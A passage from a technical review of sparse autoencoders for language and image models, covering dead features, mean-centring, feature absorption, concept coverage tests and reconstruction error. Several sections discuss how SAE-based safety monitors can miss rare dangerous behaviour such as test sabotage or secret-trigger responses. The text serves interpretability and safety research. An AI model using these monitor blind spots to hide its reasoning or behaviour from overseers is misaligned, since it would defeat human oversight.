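4. If a feature's shift is below −C‖σ‖/√n, even the largest signal cannot bring its reading above zero. Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation of the shifts gives −C‖σ‖/‖μ‖, which is −C/γ.

The share of features that ReLU keeps at zero on every input is therefore:

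P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The activation size, n, cancels out. When γ is near zero, almost no features start dead. As γ grows, the share that start dead approaches 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean.

In a TopK SAE with M features, a reading also has to be among the k largest. When γ is large, the k features with the largest shifts take nearly all the places on every input. The bar is then roughly the shift that only a fraction k/M of features exceed, which is t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/M) standard deviations above zero. Putting this bar in place of zero gives:

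P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

Suppose γ = 15, close to the value for AlphaFold3, with k = 64 and M = 8,192. Then C/γ is 0.284, and the share of features dead under ReLU, because their readings are always negative, is Φ(−0.284), or about 39%. With t_k = 2.42, the TopK formula gives Φ(2.14), or about 98% dead. This includes the 39% already dead under ReLU; the other 59% have positive readings on some inputs but never rank high enough to be selected. Simon and colleagues measured about 98% dead on AlphaFold3 before training. At γ = 5, the formulas give 20% dead under ReLU and 94% under TopK. At γ = 1, only about one feature in 100,000 is dead under ReLU.

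The sample size N has little effect on the share of features dead by ReLU. Raising N from 10,000 to a million increases C from 3.72 to 4.75, which at γ = 15 lowers that share only from 40% to 38%.

### Testing the formula

Simon and colleagues first generated artificial activations in which they could set γ. Death rates rose steadily with γ and closely followed the ReLU formula, while the TopK formula became accurate above γ = 3. The rates followed the same curves whether the researchers changed γ through the mean or the variation, which supports the claim that the death rate depends on their ratio.

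They then measured γ and initial death rates in 454 layers across 19 models of text, images, proteins and DNA. Without fitting anything to these data, they found a rank correlation between γ and the death rate of 0.82 for features dead by ReLU and 0.89 for features dead by TopK, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

γ works less well when a model's tokens have activations of very different lengths, because the longest ones inflate σ and hide the offset. Simon and colleagues therefore rescale every token before measuring γ. Without this step, the correlation within the image model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, the opposite sign to the one expected. Real signals also sometimes have more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. In one ESM3 layer, the largest signal was typically 8.0 standard deviations from zero instead of the 4.3 expected from a normal distribution, so some features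 fired that the ReLU formula counts as dead. In such layers, the formula's result is closer to an upper bound on the number of dead features.

### Why training repairs the damage slowly

An SAE can in principle learn to remove the offset. The design that Simon and colleagues studied subtracts the decoder's starting point, c, from the activation before encoding it. If training moves c to the mean, the shifts vanish and the dead features can fire again.

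On artificial activations with γ = 20, most of the outranked dead features, which had positive readings, recovered within about 200,000 training steps, as the strengths of the live features fell and lowered the threshold for the top k. Dead features with permanently negative readings recovered much more slowly, and some were still dead after 2 million steps. When the researchers held c fixed, none of the features with negative readings recovered, but the outranked features recovered almost as before.

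This happens because c learns the mean slowly. The gradient for an encoder weight scales with the input, so a larger mean produces larger updates to the encoder but not to c. Live features therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, which leaves little error to push c toward it. With all the features frozen, c reached about 99% of the mean within 120,000 steps, but in normal training it had reached only about 87% after a million. At γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps.

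After 100,000 steps, c had covered less than 0.3% of the distance to the mean in AlphaFold3, the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 and one ESM3 layer. The absolute size of the mean matters as well as γ. In a separate comparison, AlphaFold3 and another ESM3 layer both started with about 98% of features dead and γ near 15, but AlphaFold3's mean was 160 times larger. After equal training, AlphaFold3's death rate was unchanged, while the ESM3 layer's had fallen to 83%.

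In this implementation, AuxK applies ReLU to the dead features' readings, so a feature whose readings are always negative still gets no gradient. AuxK also does not make c learn faster. Its main benefit is preventing new deaths. As live features' strengths shrink early in training, some features' readings fall below zero and stay there, and AuxK helps prevent this. At γ = 20 without AuxK, these new deaths cancelled about half of the recovery among outranked features. AuxK prevented nearly all of them up to γ = 20, but made almost no difference at γ = 30. Ghost gradients did not fix offset deaths either. Simon and colleagues suspect that the exponential function yields too small a gradient when a reading is far below zero.

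### Centring and whitening

The direct remedy, called mean-centring, is to set c to the mean before training starts. This removes the shift from every reading and adds no computation when the SAE runs. On ESM3, 83% of features started dead without centring and almost none with it. On AlphaFold3, centring cut that share from 98% to less than 5%. In a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead at the end of training without centring, about 25% with AuxK alone, and almost none with centring.

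Simon and colleagues then used 187 protein concepts to test whether the surviving features represented more of biology. They counted a concept as captured if at least one feature detected it with an F1 score above 0.7. (F1 combines the share of a feature's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects.) On this test, centring helped more than quadrupling the number of features. A centred SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73.

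However, keeping features alive did not guarantee that they covered every concept. The centred SAE with 8,192 features missed 60 of the 187 concepts. The test was somewhat favourable, because the researchers had chosen these concepts from a list of 833 for being at least moderately detectable in an earlier protein model.

The choice of centre also affects how many features start dead. In four models, a few tokens with extremely large activations pull the mean far from the typical token. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of features started dead without centring, 89% with centring on the mean, and none with centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations.

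Bricken and colleagues had already used centring, setting c in the same way, but some later work left it out, and Simon and colleagues found no clear account of when it was needed. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), Bouchacourt and Brison, who trained SAEs to explain searches of medical documents, describe starting at the geometric median as best practice. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) takes a related approach. As Simon and colleagues describe it, this approach sets each feature's encoder offset so that the feature fires at a target rate from the start.

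Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layers of several models, and centring left many features dead only in the DNA model Evo1. There it lowered the share of features dead before training from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Evo1's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but 99% of their variance lies along four directions. Features that point along those directions have the largest readings on almost every input and take the top k places. The problem was milder in early layers of four other models, where 21% to 26% of features were still dead after centring.

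Whitening solves this by rotating and rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It removed all initial deaths in every model tested, including Evo1. Rescaling each of the activation's numbers separately still left 49% of features dead in Evo1, because it doesn't remove the correlations between those numbers.

Unlike centring, whitening makes an error in a direction that barely varied before count as much as an error in a dominant one, so the SAE learns a different dictionary. This could help safety work, since a concept that matters may account for very little variance, but it could also make the SAE learn features for noise. Simon and colleagues suggest whitening only if the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry the variance, is below about 2% of the number of activation dimensions.

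### Correlated directions as a rival explanation

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace dead features to overlap between the dictionary's directions. With a fixed dictionary, each activation has a best sparse set of feature strengths under the L1 penalty, which the encoder must approximate in a single step. If several directions nearly coincide, a tiny change in the activation can switch the best set from one feature to another. A one-step encoder cannot follow these abrupt switches, and some features end up with negative readings and no gradient.

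The instability grows quickly as two features overlap more. If both are active and their directions have cosine similarity ρ, one factor in the sensitivity of the best answer is 1/(1 − ρ). This factor is 1 when the directions are at right angles, 10 at ρ = 0.9 and 100 at ρ = 0.99.

As a remedy, Chaudhry and colleagues propose an adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE). It adds a penalty on squared strengths, which makes the best answer change more smoothly, and gives each feature its own L1 penalty based on how active it has been. They compared it with TopK on artificial data whose directions overlap heavily (ρ = 0.9), on the small language model Pythia 70M and on Llama 3.1 8B:

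| Activations | Approximate L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, AEN-SAE | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, ρ = 0.9 | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia 70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
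| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The AEN-SAE usually had fewer dead features, but it reconstructed activations less accurately on both language models. On Llama at an L0 of about 32, it had nearly four times as many live features as the TopK SAE and explained less than half as much variance. Chaudhry and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the extra features or whether those features covered more concepts.

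The TopK death rates are also higher than standard training would be expected to produce, because none of the runs used AuxK or resampling. The encoder the paper describes does not subtract c from the activation either. A feature with negative readings on every input therefore cannot recover, whatever the cause.

The artificial test may not separate the effect of overlap from that of an offset. Chaudhry and colleagues make the directions overlap by giving them all a shared component. If 16 features are active at a time, each with strength 1, their shared components add up to a large vector that is the same on every input. Ignoring noise, γ is then about 12, and for 1,024 features the formula from Simon and colleagues predicts that about 96% are dead under TopK before training, close to the 97.7% in the table. This is a rough estimate, since varying strengths would lower γ, but it suggests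 that centring might have prevented many of these deaths. Neither paper tests the other's remedy.

It is also unclear why the AEN-SAE keeps features alive. Its formula gives inactive features the largest L1 penalties, which should make them less likely to recover, yet the paper attributes the Pythia results to heavier penalties on the most active features. The squared penalty or the lack of a top-k cutoff could explain the results instead.

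### Deaths at very low L0

Some features die even when the offset is small and a remedy is in use. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 features on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, about 34 of which are active at a time. Judging by the published settings, γ was probably below 0.3, too small for the offset to matter. BatchTopK SAEs still had more dead features at an L0 of 15 than at higher L0 values, despite using AuxK.

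Dead features were a worse problem in Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct each activation several times, using only the first 128 features, then the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. Standard AuxK trains dead features on the error left by the full dictionary, but a dead feature among the first 128 could also help reduce the much larger error left when only those 128 are used. Computing a separate auxiliary loss for each group reduced the number of dead features but did not eliminate them.

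Most of these features still fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive within the window that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. SAEs with an L1 penalty avoided the problem as long as the penalty rose gradually. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next, had no dead features.

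Simon and colleagues also saw features die from sparsity pressure alone. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a centred SAE started with no dead features, but a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of its features during training. Setting the learning rate too high had a similar effect.

### Which causes apply to language models

Offsets are milder in the language models that Simon and colleagues tested. In the layers they list, 4% to 10% of features were dead before training in two Pythia models, 33% in GPT-2 and 51% to 68% in two ModernBERT models. Centring reduced all of these figures to zero. Training usually revived dead features even without centring, and for every language model on which they trained SAEs, they found settings that left no dead features.

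This reassuring finding comes from small models and small dictionaries. The SAEs had 8,192 features, and none of the language models had more than about 410 million weights. Large transformers often develop a few dimensions with unusually large values, so γ could be higher in them. Anyone training an SAE on a larger model can first measure γ on a sample of activations, and centring as a precaution takes almost no compute.

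The published figures for Claude 3 Sonnet imply that an offset left at most about 2% of SAE features dead at the start of training. Templeton and colleagues' encoder does not subtract c, so any feature that started with negative readings on every training token would have stayed dead. Only about 2% of features were dead in the 1-million-feature SAE. The larger SAEs used the same layer, and the share of features that ReLU leaves dead at the start does not depend on dictionary size. Nearly all of the deaths in the 4-million and 34-million-feature SAEs must therefore have happened during training.

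Templeton and colleagues did not identify why the features died, but a plausible cause is that larger dictionaries add features for rarer concepts, and these features receive fewer updates. Simon and colleagues describe a related problem with Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales each update using running averages of past gradients. If a feature is inactive for a long time, those averages become outdated, and the update when it next fires can be large enough to make it inactive again. A version of Adam that updates the averages only when a feature has a gradient reduces these deaths.

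AuxK is better suited to deaths during training than to deaths caused by a large offset, which fits the low rate of dead features in OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE. If similar methods had kept every feature alive in Anthropic's largest SAE, it would have had about 22 million more live features. Those features would still have needed enough examples to learn rare concepts, and some might have duplicated concepts the SAE already covered.

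## Tests against known concepts

A dictionary with more live features has room for more concepts, but counting them doesn't show which concepts it covers. The most direct check is to list concepts the model certainly knows and look for each one in the dictionary.

### Boroughs, elements and foods

Templeton and colleagues did this with their three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept on a list, their search had three steps:

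1. Give Sonnet a prompt that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record which features fire on the last token.
2. Take the five strongest features and have Sonnet write a description of what each one fires on.
3. Have a person judge whether any description gives the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the feature.

The third step was fairly strict. A feature for mid-20th-century physicists "such as Richard Feynman" did not qualify, but one for those physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", narrowly qualified.

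Sonnet can list all 32 London boroughs when asked and can name dozens of streets in many of them, but the 34-million-feature SAE had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Some of those 13 may have a feature that the search missed, since it considers only five features on one token and relies on Sonnet's descriptions. Sonnet might also recall some boroughs without having a separate direction for each in the middle layer, the only layer these SAEs cover. Training a probe for each borough on the same activations could distinguish between these explanations.

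Templeton and colleagues ran the search on 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories to find out which concepts get a feature. The categories were chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They chose single words with few other common meanings and counted how often each appears in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements mentioned often almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Larger SAEs had features for rarer concepts, and the frequency above which concepts had features was similar in all four categories.

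In each SAE, a concept was more likely than not to have a feature once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one over the number of live features. For the largest SAE, with about 12 million live features, that threshold is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. The probability of having a feature rises gradually with frequency, and when it is plotted against frequency times the number of live features, the three SAEs follow nearly the same S-shaped curve. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live features. Training an SAE that large could take more compute than pretraining the model.

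Word counts are an imperfect measure of how common a concept is (a search for "lead" also finds uses unrelated to the metal). A harder problem is that the SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's, so words that are rare in one are rare in the other. A missing feature may therefore mean that the SAE was trained on too few examples, or that Sonnet learned the concept only weakly. Training the SAE on more examples would help only in the first case.

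A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction, because several features together may express it. Templeton and colleagues give an example in which a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York state could together represent New York City. To find such a concept, an auditor would have to know which combination to look for. Combinations can also be ambiguous, since Buffalo arguably fits both descriptions too.

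Some of the extra features in a larger dictionary divide a concept that a smaller one already covers, which researchers call feature splitting. The smallest SAE has one San Francisco feature, while the middle one has two and the largest has eleven, each more specific. Other extra features cover new concepts. The two larger SAEs have a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features, with no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

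### How many samples a rare concept needs

An SAE cannot learn a concept that never occurs in its training activations. As Koriagin and colleagues point out, if a concept occurs with probability p in each of U independent samples, the chance that it is absent from all of them is:

P(absent) = (1 − p)^U

For small p this is close to e^(−pU), where pU is the expected number of occurrences. With 40 million samples, the chances are:

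| Frequency of the concept | Expected occurrences | Chance of being absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 40 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 4 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.4 | 67% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.04 | 96% |

Explained variance levelled off at 40 million distinct activations for the 32,000-feature SAEs that Koriagin and colleagues trained on general web text. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would probably not appear in a buffer of that size.

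The reconstruction score can level off while rare concepts are still missing, because they barely affect it. If a concept appears in one of every ten million tokens, and those tokens vary about as much as others, they account for about a ten-millionth of the total variance. Failing to reconstruct them at all would lower explained variance by about 0.0000001, or 1/50,000 of the 0.005 that Koriagin and colleagues treated as negligible.

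A rare name that appears once in a document often appears again a few lines later. If a concept accounts for one in ten million tokens but comes in runs of ten, a buffer of 40 million tokens contains 0.4 runs on average. The chance that the concept is absent is then 67%, compared with 2% if its occurrences were independent. For rare concepts, a buffer drawn from many different documents is therefore better than an equally large one drawn from a few long ones.

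A concept that appears in the buffer may still lack a feature. If Anthropic's rule carried over, a concept would need to occur about once in 32,000 tokens, or about 1,200 times in 40 million, to have an even chance of a feature in a 32,000-feature dictionary. This figure is rough because the rule comes from a different model and SAE design, but it implies that a wide range of concepts are almost certainly in the buffer and yet probably lack a feature. At this dictionary size, the limited number of features excludes far more concepts than the limited number of samples does.

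### Rare and dangerous behaviour

Many dangerous subjects, such as deception and biological weapons, are common in text, and Anthropic's SAEs have features for both. The behavior an auditor most wants to catch may be much rarer, such as one particular way of sabotaging a test or a reaction to a secret trigger phrase. General text may contain no examples of it, so an SAE trained on that text could lack a feature for it. A good reconstruction score would not show that the feature was missing, and a general deception feature might not fire.

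*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 critique by a researcher who had also trained SAEs, distinguishes the chance that a concept is present when its feature fires, which Anthropic measured for selected features, from the chance that an important concept has a feature at all. As a rough check on the second, the critic took 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed from its smallest SAE and looked for related ones in the list from its largest. Only 7 had a counterpart. Those without a counterpart included phishing attacks and the enrichment steps in building a nuclear weapon.

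This is weak evidence of a gap, because Anthropic's lists were not exhaustive. One commenter estimated an 80% chance that searching the full dictionary would find at least some of the missing 15. In a separate comment, a researcher who had helped train an SAE on only chess data, which produced only chess features, recommended training on many texts that contain the concepts of interest.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) developed a procedure based on a similar idea in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They started with a general SAE with 16,384 features and a seed of 9,200 tokens of physics writing. They used a retrieval program to find 13.9 million tokens of similar text in a large web collection, then continued training the SAE on that text. They counted a token as covered if it was among the ten tokens that at least one feature promotes most strongly in the model's output. The specialised SAE covered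 a clearly larger share of rare tokens in physics papers than the same SAE after further training on general text. Token coverage is only a proxy for having a feature for a concept, but many of the additional tokens covered were physics terms.

They also changed the loss to put more weight on badly reconstructed examples, which are more likely to contain rare concepts. In place of the average loss over N examples, training minimises:

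(1/t) × log[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N]

For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2. With t = 5, the formula gives about 2.86, close to the higher loss. According to Muhamed and colleagues, this loss function covers more rare concepts but gives less fine-grained control over each one.

Training a specialised SAE requires seed text about the danger, so somebody must already suspect it. An auditor who has labelled examples could train a probe instead. The specialised SAE has an advantage over a probe when the auditor can name a field but not the individual concepts within it.

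### Feature absorption

An SAE can have a clear, readable feature for a concept that fails to fire on some examples of that concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption* by testing whether SAEs have features for the first letter of a word. First letters make a good test because the right answer is known for every word and a linear probe can read it from the activations.

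In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word and a probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead.

Feature 1085 carried the missing information. Its direction overlaps only slightly with the probe's "starts with S" direction (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's). However, it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as feature 6510 usually does on the words it responds to, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the S component from feature 1085's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant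 effect.

The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement whenever one concept implies another. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. A dictionary with one feature for each concept reconstructs this activation with two features of strength 1. A dictionary with a single feature along the combined direction reconstructs it equally well with one feature of strength √2. This lowers the penalty from 2λ to λ if the penalty counts active features, or to about 1.41λ if it is an L1 penalty. Reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to detect that the "starts with S" feature is no longer active on "short".

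Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment with four known concepts and a four-feature SAE. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made concept 1, present in 5% of samples, occur only with concept 0, present in 25%. The feature for concept 0 stopped firing whenever concept 1 was present, so it missed a fifth of its cases. The feature for concept 1 became the sum of both concepts' directions. The other two concepts, which still occurred independently, were unaffected.

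To count such cases in language models, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main features for that letter fired. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that feature's direction overlapped with the probe's. The absorption rate is the share of the letter's correctly classified words that are cases of absorption. It is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words on which the main feature fires weakly or several other features encode the letter together. The measure also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the first-letter information to another token.

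Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. A larger dictionary covers rarer concepts, as in the borough results, but it also gives general features more exceptions. More data doesn't reliably reduce absorption either. In the replay experiments by Koriagin and colleagues, absorption rose with the number of distinct activations for two of the three dictionary sizes they checked, even as reconstruction improved.

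Ordinary splitting does less harm because an auditor who finds the separate features can combine them. One SAE, for example, has separate features for words starting with lowercase and uppercase L. For "short", an auditor couldn't tell from the label of feature 1085 that the feature also carries information about S. A safety monitor could fail in the same way. Phishing is a kind of fraud, so a dictionary with a phishing feature might have a fraud feature that doesn't activate on phishing emails. Chanin and colleagues give bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where this would matter.

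Absorption also means that a search like Anthropic's, with a single prompt per concept, can show that a feature exists but not that it fires on all the concept's cases. A search that tested only the S word "short" would have missed feature 6510. With almost any other S word, it would have found the feature but not its failure to fire on "short".

### Artificial activations with known answers

Researchers can avoid incomplete lists by building activations from concepts they choose. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) placed 3,200 random concept directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 concepts present in each sample. The researchers trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so the dictionary had the right size and sparsity. They then checked how closely the nearest SAE direction matched each concept.

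When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 of the 3,200 concepts with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit on active features for each sample leaves less room for alternative solutions.

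In a more realistic version, the concepts' frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others 7% to 9%, almost exclusively the most common ones. If the recovered concepts were exactly the most common, TopK's cut-off was about one sample in 1,100 and the others' was about one in 35. Anthropic's rule predicts a cut-off near one in 3,200, so the rule seems to depend on the data and the type of SAE.

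Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench (February 2026) to be larger and closer to a real model. Its 16,384 concepts share 768 dimensions. Some tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies in which a specific concept can occur only with its more general parent. The directions are also less crowded, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between a concept and its closest neighbour, compared with roughly 0.35 in the 100-dimensional test by a similar calculation.

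They trained five types of SAE and scored each feature as a detector of the concept it matched best. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the activations contained enough information to do better. Raising L0 made features miss fewer cases but fire wrongly more often, and no setting came close to perfect detection.

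Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but recovered the concepts poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the concepts into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance, but their features matched the concepts less well. The SAEs had learned to use accidental overlaps between directions.

The SAEs had 4,096 features for 16,384 concepts, so at least three-quarters of the concepts could not have a feature of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio of features to concepts because SAEs for language models probably also have too few features. The F1 of 0.88 therefore does not mean that the dictionary covers 88% of the concepts. The rarest concepts were meant to occur about once in 2,000 samples, so the benchmark does not test anything close to the one-in-a-billion case.

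Both tests use artificial data in which every concept is a direction, as the theory behind SAEs assumes, so failures cannot be due to concepts stored in some other form. Success would be weaker evidence about real models, because nobody knows how many concepts they have, how those concepts are related or which other complications the artificial data leaves out. However, SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including probes outperforming SAE features, so its ranking of SAE types is more credible than its absolute scores.

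### Concepts labelled by people

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used real activations and human labels. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. One of their two sets of photographs has labels for 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast, and the other has labels for 80 kinds of object. For each label, they found the feature whose firing pattern best matched it, as measured by F1.

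An untrained SAE with random weights also scored higher as it grew, for both models and both sets of photographs, because a larger dictionary has more features that could match a concept by chance. If 10 of 100 images show a striped breast and each random feature fires on 10 images, a typical feature fires on about one striped image, for an F1 of 0.1. The best of 128 such features will most likely fire on four striped images, and the best of 4,096 on five, so the top F1 rises from 0.4 to 0.5 without any training.

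Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. On CLIP's bird images, the corrected score peaked at 512 features for BatchTopK and 256 for Matryoshka, while TopK improved up to 2,048. On the object photographs, larger dictionaries mostly helped or made little difference. Any test that picks the best match from a dictionary needs this correction. Accidental matches are less of a concern in Anthropic's borough search, where a feature counts only if its description names the concept.

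They also allowed up to three features to represent a label together. After choosing the best single feature, the procedure adds another that covers images still missed, and stops when an addition no longer helps. These groups beat single features for every type of SAE, which supports Templeton and colleagues' caveat about concepts spread over several features. The groups still scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations.

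A feature can match a label without detecting what the label describes. In one SAE, the feature that best matched "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including an image with no visible ball. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the pattern on a bird's breast, and checked whether the matched features changed accordingly. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this test. On bird images, the scores of TopK SAEs for CLIP peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply as the dictionary grew, even while their label-matching scores were still rising. Some of the apparent gain in coverage from a larger dictionary therefore came from features that only correlated with the labelled concepts.

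Rare attributes were a problem here too. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the four images that most strongly activated the features matched to that attribute showed it. Features matched to "orange upperparts" also fired on birds with orange underparts, so they had detected the colour but not its position. Some birds with visibly striped breasts lacked the "striped" label, which lowers the score of a feature that correctly detects stripes.

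### Concepts nobody listed

A feature that matches nothing on the list may represent a real concept that the annotators left out. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched features represent backgrounds or simple visual patterns that the image model uses. If so, a low matching rate can result from an incomplete list as well as from a poor dictionary.

Finding a feature for every concept on a list also has limited value, because the lists in these studies are not random samples. Anthropic's frequency experiment used single words with one main meaning, and the researchers who tested mean-centring chose their protein concepts partly because they were detectable. If an auditor instead checked 200 concepts drawn at random from everything the model represents and found a feature for each, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the model's concepts lacked one. Drawing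 that sample would require a complete list of the model's concepts, which nobody has.

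## Evidence from reconstruction error and repeated training

Researchers don't need a list of concepts to look for content that an SAE misses. They can measure what an SAE fails to reconstruct and how much the language model depends on it. They can also train the same SAE again from a different random start and check which features reappear.

### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Researchers test whether the unexplained variance affects the model's predictions by running the model with reconstructions in place of the real activations, as Google did for Gemma Scope. They measure the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

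Papers often convert the result to a percentage:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

The percentage of loss recovered is (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model), where L_model is the loss of the unmodified model, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and L_zero is the loss with every activation at that layer set to zero. This percentage makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed up to that layer and so makes L_zero very high. Suppose the model's loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 13. An SAE that raises the loss to 3 recovers 91%, although a model with a loss of 3 is far worse than one with a loss of 2.

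Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs on GPT-2 small. The smallest had 768 features, as many as the activation has dimensions, and still recovered 91.5% of the loss. The largest had 98,304 features and recovered 98.0%. Under a stricter baseline that replaces activations with their mean instead of zero, the scores fell only to 87.6% and 97.0%.

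Gao and colleagues prefer to express the increase in loss from inserting an SAE in terms of training compute. A language model's loss falls predictably as its pretraining compute grows, so they estimate how much compute would produce a model with the same loss as the one containing the SAE. OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss on GPT-4 against the zero baseline, but with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

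Both figures can be true of the same SAE. In the example with losses of 2 and 13, recovering 98.2% means a loss of about 2.2. If training the model with a tenth of the compute would also raise the loss by 0.2, then the SAE degrades the model as much as a 90% cut in training compute.

Each further reduction in loss takes more compute as a model improves, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is a bigger setback than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. A capable model might predict most common tokens well with only a small part of what it has learned. A dictionary that lacked half of the model's concepts, or even 90% of them, might therefore raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. The 10% figure is also for only one SAE at one layer. Tracing how features in one layer affect those in another requires inserting several SAEs, and their errors may add up.

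This is good evidence that the dictionary lacks something GPT-4 uses, but it does not show that 90% of GPT-4's concepts are missing, since nobody knows how compute converts into concepts. Converting loss into compute also requires a reliable curve of loss against compute, which is hard to obtain for most models.

An SAE can be useful despite this loss. A monitor can read the features while the model runs on its real activations, so the model's predictions do not get worse. A researcher looking for hypotheses about a model's behaviour needs only some of the informative features. The loss matters more for a monitor that has to catch every instance of a dangerous concept, because the concept may be in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

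### What the error contains

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula relating GPT-4 reconstruction error to dictionary size and sparsity. It implies that even an infinitely large dictionary would leave about 20% of the variance in activations unexplained with 32 active features, or 16% with 512. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which no dictionary could represent efficiently.

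Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the errors of published SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. They found that the size of the error was largely predictable from the activation. Outside the first and last few layers, a linear probe typically explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

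They then fitted the best linear map from the activation to the error, which explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. This divides the error into a linear part, which the map predicts, and a nonlinear remainder. If a concept has no feature, its direction is missing from the reconstruction and appears in the error. A linear map can often estimate the concept's strength from the activation, so missing concepts should contribute mainly to the linear part.

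In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the linear part of the reconstruction error shrank as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. In other layers, the nonlinear part seemed to fall somewhat. If the middle-layer pattern continues, larger dictionaries will keep capturing concepts that smaller ones miss but will not remove the nonlinear error.

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features. Its length was harder to predict from the activation. An SAE trained on it reached an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for one trained on the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. These differences are modest. Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the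 nonlinear part is not harmless noise.

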